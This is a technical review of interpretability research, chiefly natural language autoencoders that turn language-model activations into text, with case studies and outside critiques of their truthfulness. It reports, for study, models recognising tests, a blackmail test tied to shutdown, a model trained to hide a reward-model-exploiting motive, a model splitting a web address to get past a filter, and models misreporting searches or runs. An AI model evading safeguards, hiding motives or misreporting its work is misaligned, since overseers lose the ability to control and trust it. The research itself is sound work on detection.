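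Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some other measures of convergence are unreliable. Models with longer vectors can appear more similar by chance, and models with more layers have more pairs of layers that could happen to match. To correct for this, they shuffled which image went with which caption and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares all the items at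 once, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between lists of neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection, which also applies to comparisons of nearest neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the average overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 1.35 items to 0.08. Given a photograph of a car, an image model searching the larger collection might find another car in the same pose, while a language model might find a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable if the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models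 still agreed about broad groups. The trend towards greater overlap also levelled off for recent language models.

This objection is weaker for translation between text models. Overlap between two models of the same kind stayed stable in the larger collections, and vec2vec worked best between text models. Koepke and colleagues still include vec2vec among results from restricted settings, and they argue that these results do not extend to large, varied collections of images and text. Its poor results with CLIP are consistent with that view.

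In the most recent reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues' comparison mixed up two questions: whether models agree about nearby items or the whole collection, and whether they agree about which items are related or about exact distances. To separate these questions, they joined all the items in each model's space into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the pairs joined in both networks. This agreement across the whole collection survived the correction for chance and generally grew with model capability. But when they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The same happened with neighbouring items.

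vec2vec needs the stronger kind of agreement, because it tries to preserve how similar each pair of vectors is. Text models evidently agree about this closely enough for many ordinary passages. None of these studies of convergence tested agents that had invented a code without learning from human text or pictures.

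## Natural language autoencoders: training a model to put its activations into words

Like vec2vec's attacker, someone studying a language model can easily collect pairs of texts and vectors, by running the model on texts and recording its activations. But those pairs only link an activation to the text the model has processed so far. Researchers usually want to know what the model has computed from that text, such as which rhyme it is preparing or whether it represents the conversation as a test.

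### Earlier ways to read an activation

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. It might give "rabbit" a high score, but it cannot produce a sentence. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a few components from a learned list, and a person or another model then has to work out what each component stands for. In Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted an activation into a prompt and had a language model interpret it in ordinary text.

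Models do this much better after training. For LatentQA, Pan and colleagues recorded activations from conversations in which a prompt had told the assistant how to behave, for example to bring up quantum mechanics. They then trained a model to answer questions about the activations, using the prompt as the source of correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained such models on more varied tasks and called them activation oracles. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that one of these could identify the secret word of a model trained to hint at the word without stating it. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they invented details when asked for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data.

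To train a reader like this, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers. They know the answers to questions about a prompt they wrote themselves, but not to questions about why a model gave a strange reply, so they have to hope that training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. The same problem arises in training the reporter in the guarded diamond example.

### A round trip through English

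In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for correct answers by translating each activation into text and back. They work mainly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their system, a verbalizer turns an activation into a text, which they call an explanation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation.

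Both halves begin as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It never receives the text that the target model was processing. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, plus a final learned step that outputs the new vector. Its only input is the explanation.

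Starting from copies helps because a language model already connects its own vectors with English. A network from the driving game could not have become its own verbalizer, since it had never learned any human language.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the target model on ordinary text and record activations from one layer, usually in the middle or somewhat later.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations of each activation *h*.
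3. Have the reconstructor turn every explanation into a vector *ĥ*, and measure its squared distance from *h*.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that explanations that led to small distances become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors move closer to the originals.

Both halves therefore learn to reduce the same loss,

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² ],

the squared distance averaged over activations and explanations. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

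FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose, for example, that activations had only two numbers and that (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) were equally common. Guessing their average, (0.7, 0.7), would give a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A reconstructor that got only halfway from the average to the right answer, to (0.65, 0.75) for the first vector, would still have an FVE of 0.75, because its squared error would be 0.005, a quarter of 0.02.

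Neither copy works at first. A language model doesn't normally receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and the untrained verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary listing the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. For a text about Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Joseon", the summary included the need to complete the dynasty's name. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

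Reinforcement learning then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

The explanations kept the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs under headings. The authors admit that their request for summaries "deliberately leads the witness", because they asked Claude to imagine what a model must be thinking about. When an explanation reads like a record of someone's thoughts, that style comes at least partly from the warm start, so it is not evidence that the target model thinks in sentences.

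### What the reward leaves open

The loss measures only the distance between vectors, so it doesn't require explanations to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some explanations degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. To help keep the text readable, the researchers used a KL penalty as well as the warm start. The penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward when its probabilities for the next word move away from those of a reference model. It doesn't ensure that the text is true, because a false sentence can be just as ordinary as a true one. In the game where agents translated French into German through English, for example, "a punk sits on a rock" was an ordinary sentence but a false description.

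The verbalizer might also pass information to the reconstructor through a private code in its choice of words. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstructing the activations. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. Later studies from outside Anthropic, including *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and Denamganaï's, tested the explanations.

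A verbalizer could also score well by guessing the text the target model had read. Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method, considered this the method's main problem. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev points out that an explanation only has to put the reconstructor in a state similar to the original. Repeating the original text would do this very well, since the reconstructor is an adapted copy of the target model.

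Chalnev trained a smaller system on the open model Qwen3-8B. Its texts were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but they often got the content wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one text described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also tested activations from multiplication problems with two-digit answers. None of the 50 texts contained the correct answer, although a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, identified the answer's first digit every time. A text can evidently identify an activation without revealing the information in it that a reader wants.

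Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations became more informative during training, using five settings where they could predict what an activation would contain. Scores rose along with FVE for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that training helps, but not that the explanations reveal anything a reader could not get from the text.

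### A rhyme planned in advance

One case study examined whether an explanation would mention a rhyme the model had not yet written. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found with other tools that an earlier model, Claude Haiku 3.5, already represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The autoencoder's explanation of the activation at the line break likewise mentioned a rabbit several times. It also wrongly attributed to the text a phrase about wearing a white jacket.

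With a reconstructor, researchers can test an explanation by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned the original and edited explanations into vectors, took the difference Δ between them, and added it to the activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

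This is good evidence that the reconstructor connects "rabbit" and "mouse" with directions that matter to the target model, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer found a plan in the activation. If a person had written both versions of the explanation, the reconstructor would still have produced a vector that pushed the model from rabbits towards mice. The added vector may also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general, a possibility the paper raises.

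They tried to rule that out with an edit that did not name the desired answer. A formula in the instructions to Opus 4.6 showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting difference to the activation at that point. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

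The explanation had therefore described something that influenced the choice of number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, and nobody knew why. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The word "vodka" in the user's message doesn't seem to have been the cause, because references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

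They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, explanations repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was probably not just naming foreign languages at random.

The references were so persistent that the researchers suspected someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such examples would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

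Finding the faulty examples is stronger support than any further explanation could have been, because they exist whether or not the verbalizer works. It confirms the general theme, that the model was preparing for a particular language. It is less certain that the model also represented the user as a native speaker of that language, since a model about to write Russian would represent "Russian" in any case. This uncertainty did not matter for the search. The search also didn't require anyone to know what question to ask, which the authors consider the main advantage over activation oracles. Asking an oracle whether the user was Russian would already have suggested the answer.

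### Signs that a model recognises a test

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations to check whether it behaves safely. A model that recognises a staged situation might behave better there than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and they would also like to detect it when the model doesn't mention it.

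One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, one explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. Another model judged whether each explanation described the situation as a test, and a single positive judgment was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time.

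This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method flagged 16% of transcripts on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real use, it flagged less than 1% of conversations on Claude's website and 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations.

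The comparison with real use is essential because one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, which magnifies small error rates. If the method wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would flag 4.9% of transcripts that contained no awareness (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The baseline is also imprecise, since two flags in 50 Claude Code transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% for SWE-bench is well above that range, but evaluations just over the 5% threshold are not clearly different from ordinary programming.

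The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model's suspicion of a test appeared more often in its own writing than in the explanations. The explanations covered only fifty tokens of a reply that runs to thousands, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents something as a test, so the researchers changed how test-like the situations were and checked whether the measurements changed accordingly. They had Claude rewrite prompts for 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 cases, although several differences were within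 the margin of error.

In another experiment, they changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting a vector associated with being tested. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. This is less convincing than the rewriting experiment because they changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the explanations may simply have described the added vector.

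These results support the authors' limited conclusion that the measurements rise and fall with evaluation awareness. The authors do not claim that a score of 20% means the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. It is also hard to distinguish the target model's conclusions from the verbalizer's. The verbalizer is also a version of Claude, so if an activation represents a software bug described in a certain format, the verbalizer could infer on its own that the problem probably comes from SWE-bench. The authors think this is less likely than with a follow-up question to the target model, because the verbalizer gets only one activation, not the whole conversation.

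### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

A firmer test used a model with a secret that researchers had planted. Colleagues of the team running the test had deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to write answers that reward models would score highly. Reward models score answers during training, and high-scoring answers tend to become more common. The colleagues first trained Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

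An AI agent then investigated the model by questioning it and using other tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model's odd habits exploited what it had learned about reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations.

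In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for something that brought out one of the habits, such as a recipe, and found explanations that described the added chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders produced components for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

The autoencoder was never trained on the fictional documents, but its two halves began as copies of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer already carried what Haiku had learned about the Oxford study when its training began. Some of what it wrote may have come from that earlier learning rather than from the activation. An auditor can use the secret either way, but the text is a translation only if it came from the activation.

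The advantage also depended on the circumstances:

- When agents could search only the early training data, which included the fictional documents, many found the study almost immediately by looking for "reward model". The autoencoder gave no benefit.
- When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, where the documents were not. They did worse than with the early data alone, and here the autoencoder helped.
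- An autoencoder for a later layer of the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

The evaluation also used a revised scoring rule, because the earlier one gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The new rule applied to every agent and seems reasonable, but it favours tools that produce this kind of evidence. Even so, agents that had the autoencoder but no training data failed in at least 85% of their attempts.

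### False claims in the explanations

An explanation can contain confabulations, like the white jacket in the rhyme experiment. Claims about the text that the target model was reading are easy to check, so researchers used them to study when the verbalizer goes wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims, compare each with the text, and judge how specific each claim was. Haiku made some mistakes in its judgments.

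Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the title of a work, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the text. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the subject, which makes them harder to notice because they seem plausible to a reader who knows only the subject.

Anthropic's researchers also compared explanations of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in explanations of earlier tokens. The researchers therefore give more weight to repeated claims. This should filter out details that the verbalizer invents at random, but neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so they could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake several times.

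The reconstructor is only a weak check on false claims. When claims were deleted one at a time, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may still move the reconstructed vector in the right direction, which lowers the loss.

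Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat. The paper takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not itself encourage confabulation. It also means that a higher FVE does not indicate more truthful explanations, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

All these findings concern the input text. Researchers care most about claims that can't be checked against that text, such as that a model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested. The paper treats such claims as hypotheses and looks for other evidence. In one case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum (492), but the model reported the correct one (491) without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool. An analysis of which internal components had influenced the reply supported this.

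### Use in safety assessments

Anthropic released trained autoencoders for several open models, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia lets visitors try two of them. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced the service in *Natural Language Autoencoders* and asked contributors for reliable tests that developers could not easily game. Researchers may not need to train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an existing autoencoder still worked on lightly retrained versions, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

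Reading activations still takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. Anthropic therefore starts with tools that need less compute. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, linear probes scanned transcripts throughout most of the later training. An AI investigator then examined suspicious transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

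In one transcript, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter had blocked a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then split the address into fragments the filter would not recognise. Explanations of those fragments described them as a trick to get around the filter. A programmer reading the command could have concluded the same. In another transcript, the model was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it searched once, reported that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Explanations mentioned that it was running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. This would explain the early stop, but nothing in the visible text confirms it.

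Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar procedure, which the company had also used for Claude Opus 5. In this case, the model reported that one version of a game-playing program had beaten another "in my runs", although it could not run either. Explanations at that point described the experiment as invented. They suggest that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which matters for whether to call it a lie or a mistake.

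The investigators were told to look for places where the explanations differed from what the model had written. A verbalizer that sometimes confabulates will produce some of these differences by accident, and a search through many transcripts will find them. Striking examples are therefore weak evidence of how often the differences are real. Anthropic says it does not treat the explanations as reliable reports of a model's thoughts.

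For Mythos 5, Anthropic also compared three measures of evaluation awareness: the share of explanations that mentioned a test, the scores of linear probes, and the model's answer when asked how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three distinguished tests from real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed the most awareness. In tests based on real programming sessions, the probe scores were about the same as in actual use, while the explanations and the model's answers indicated much more awareness. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed.

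## Whether the explanations of activations are true

Anthropic treats the explanations from its natural language autoencoders as hypotheses about a model and checks the important ones by other means. How much checking they need depends on how often they are wrong and whether poor reconstructions help identify the wrong ones. In 2026, researchers outside the company studied both questions using autoencoders for open models.

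### Wrong in detail, informative in outline

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to judge explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. To measure accuracy, they gave the judge an explanation and the text the target model had read. The judge split the explanation into claims and marked each as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported. To measure usefulness, they gave the judge only the explanation and had it answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick which of ten passages came next.

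| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Next passage picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be wrong about nearly every detail and still reveal what a text is about. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, but it conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name. That would usually be enough to pick the right continuation out of ten.

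Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with a question that had a different answer for each. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. With explanations from autoencoders the researchers trained themselves, the probability the judge gave to the right answer rose from 50% to a typical value between 68% and 82%. The explanations therefore carried some details of the particular text, though not reliably.

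The judge did not assess claims about the model's hidden computation or about upcoming text, so these error rates leave out the claims researchers care about most. An unsupported claim may also correctly report what the model represents, though that defense does not apply to the Kristopher Ellis example. For example, the statements about a Russian-speaking user that led researchers to Opus 4.6's faulty training data would have counted as unsupported.

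Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the explanations got worse. An index combining false claims with faults in the writing rose as reconstruction accuracy rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96.

### An autoencoder that learned from false summaries

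Before reinforcement learning begins, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries written by Claude. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed these summaries to test how much the final explanations depend on them. They used Qwen2.5-7B throughout.

In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to all its explanations, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that never changed took up space that could have helped the reconstructor. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

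Reinforcement learning was much less effective at removing falsehoods. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false statements related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. At first, the reconstructor explained 33% of the variance in the activations using these false summaries, compared with 61% using ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the two autoencoders explained almost the same amount of variance.

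| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained at the end | True claims at the start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner offer two possible reasons. First, even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. Second, the false statements may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to mention Portuguese villages when a text is about Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn to infer the crafts from the villages.

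This was a small model trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 were much better, with 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people and things, and 24% of claims about details being true. Yet that autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's, so a higher reconstruction score is a poor reason to trust one autoencoder more than another.

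### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï explains the gap between reconstruction and truth by describing training and oversight as two different referential games. In training, the verbalizer is the speaker, and the reconstructor is a listener that has to rebuild one target activation from the message. The calculation includes no other activations and no rival descriptions of the same one. In oversight, a person who cannot read the activation has to use the explanation to decide which of several candidate accounts of it is true, for example whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. The verbalizer does not have these candidates when it writes, so it cannot choose words that rule out the false ones.

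Several accounts can be true of the same activation, and one account can be true of many activations. Denamganaï therefore measures how informative an account is by

*I*(*c*) = −log μ(*c*),

where μ(*c*) is the share of activations that the account *c* is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of them all and scores zero. A good explanation has to be both true and informative, but the training loss measures neither directly.

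Denamganaï tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor in place of a human overseer. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the test selected the explanation whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation. The verbalizer's own explanation was treated as the true one. The reconstructor had an advantage over a person because it had trained with the verbalizer and because the test compared its output with the activation itself.

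The true explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations (eight for each of 40 conversations). Denamganaï calls this identification. To test discrimination, Denamganaï had another language model change a single claim in each explanation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Many of these edits kept the meaning the same, such as replacing "benefits" with "advantages", so Denamganaï used only those that a judging model confirmed had changed it. The true explanation beat the edited ones 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

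The angles between the vectors help explain the result. The reconstructor's vector was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Substituting an explanation from another conversation increased the error by another 24 degrees. Falsifying one claim, which left the wording nearly unchanged, increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

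Changing a word without deliberately falsifying a claim gave scores of 48% to 51%, so the reconstructor may have had a weak preference for truth. Its output might also contain information about truth that the angle doesn't capture. A small classifier trained on that output detected another kind of altered explanation much better than the angle did, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on the one-claim rivals.

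Scoring such a test requires knowing which account is true. For an account of what the model plans or intends, that is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Denamganaï avoided it by counting a rival as false if its new content did not occur in the conversation, which only works for facts that can be checked in the transcript. Anyone with the transcript could choose between trademark and copyright without an autoencoder. Denamganaï argues that these are the easiest cases, and that failure on them is a bad sign for the rest. Denamganaï also allows that an activation might record the model's intentions more clearly than details of its input, in which case explanations could be more reliable for claims that look harder.

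The assumption that the verbalizer's explanation is true is a more serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 92.6% of the claims in explanations from a released autoencoder for the same model. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" leaves two wrong options, and no listener could be expected to beat 50%. Suppose only a fifth of the changed claims had originally been true. A listener that always picked the true claim when there was one, and otherwise guessed, would win 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time, almost exactly what Denamganaï observed. The angles are better evidence because even if the true fifth had accounted for the whole increase, each of those changes would have added only about 0.3 degrees to an error of 22.

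### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured directly how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A language model replaced one claim *c* in an explanation *z* with a false alternative, and Dingeto calculated the fall in the reconstruction score,

Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* changed),

where *r* is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. If the score fell by more than 0.05, the reconstruction counted as depending on that claim.

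Only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims passed this test, although the complete explanations scored 0.84 on average. The share was 1.6% at a stricter threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% at a looser one of 0.02. The score was still 0.75 after a paraphrase but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked all the content words. The reconstructor evidently relied on the explanation's general sense and very little on any one fact.

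The quality of the edits affects the results of such an audit. Dingeto's first editing model often rewrote surrounding words too, which made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. The model used for the final figures changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto describes 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control using topics known to be in the activations, it detected only 28% of them. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

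Many of the facts may not have been in the activation. Simple classifiers trained to read them from a single activation were about 6% accurate after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for identifying the general subject. A verbalizer that has only this activation must leave out facts that are missing from it or make them up, and training does not reward it for leaving them out.

### Private codes

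The paraphrase result suggests that this autoencoder does not rely on a private code, because rewording would have destroyed one. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion. When a model that had not trained with the pair reworded the explanations, the reconstructed vector typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have if the explanation had been replaced with one for a different activation. In 5% of cases, though, it moved more than 25% as far, and Denamganaï could not tell from the text which rewordings would cause these larger shifts.

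Private codes did appear when Dingeto trained autoencoders on very small models whose inputs were stories that followed a template. Each story introduced a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the person found. Dingeto recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, and so knew exactly what the story had contained up to that point.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and said she would go on to paint, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia", the only correct word of the four, lowered it by 0.01. The reconstructor relied on false words, including "paint", which described a part of the story the model had not reached. Like the translation agents that used "punk" for "child", the pair used ordinary words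 with their own meanings. This happened in all five runs with standard training.

An independently trained reconstructor can expose such a code. Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without the pair's explanations and repeated the one-claim test with it. Of the words that were part of a code, 53–89% affected the original reconstructor's output, compared with 8–23% for the second. The true claims that affected the original's output still affected the second's, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to the second reconstructor being less accurate.

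This check would not catch every false statement that helps reconstruction. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty might help any reconstructor that knows some history, so the check would miss the error. It is also unclear to what extent larger autoencoders use a private code. Denamganaï cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor read explanations written for another model. The explanations remained usable, but accuracy fell by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may consist of private conventions, or the two models may just represent the same texts differently.

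### Training the model to be readable

If a fact is missing from the activation, no improvement to the verbalizer will recover it. Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, is to train the target model so that its activations keep chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. During training, simple linear predictors try to recover these facts from one layer, and their errors count against the model:

loss = *L*(next token) + *w* × *L*(chosen facts),

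where *w* sets the importance of the second term.

RECAP worked almost perfectly on the small story models. New verbalizers got nearly all the chosen facts right, including Mia's forest and compass, and no private codes appeared in five runs. Loss on ordinary prediction rose by only 0.001 nats per token, equivalent to making the correct token about 0.1% less probable.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a record of which had recently occurred. When a new verbalizer mentioned one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. The reconstruction still often depended on false words. Newly trained linear probes read the same information more accurately than the verbalizer, so Dingeto recommends using a probe to check what the verbalizer writes.

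Developers would have to continue this training for as long as they kept changing the model, because the facts became much harder to read within 250 steps of removing the predictors. They would also need correct answers for everything they wanted to keep readable. Dingeto had these answers because the words were in the text, but nobody has comparable labels for a model's hidden motives. Even a readable fact may not influence what the model does. In Dingeto's tests, altering the activations that stored the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour.

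### What a single point misses

Lek and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and change how the reconstructor scores an explanation. An ordinary reconstructor must output a single vector. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). It points right, and the explanation is only that it is horizontal. This explanation is true and rules out half the possibilities, but it earns no reward.

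Without the explanation, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0). The squared distance from this guess would be 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. With the explanation, the distance is either 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. No other guess of length 1 does any better. In general, the lowest achievable average is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the mean of all the activations compatible with the explanation. Right and left cancel out, as do all four directions together, so μ is zero in both cases.

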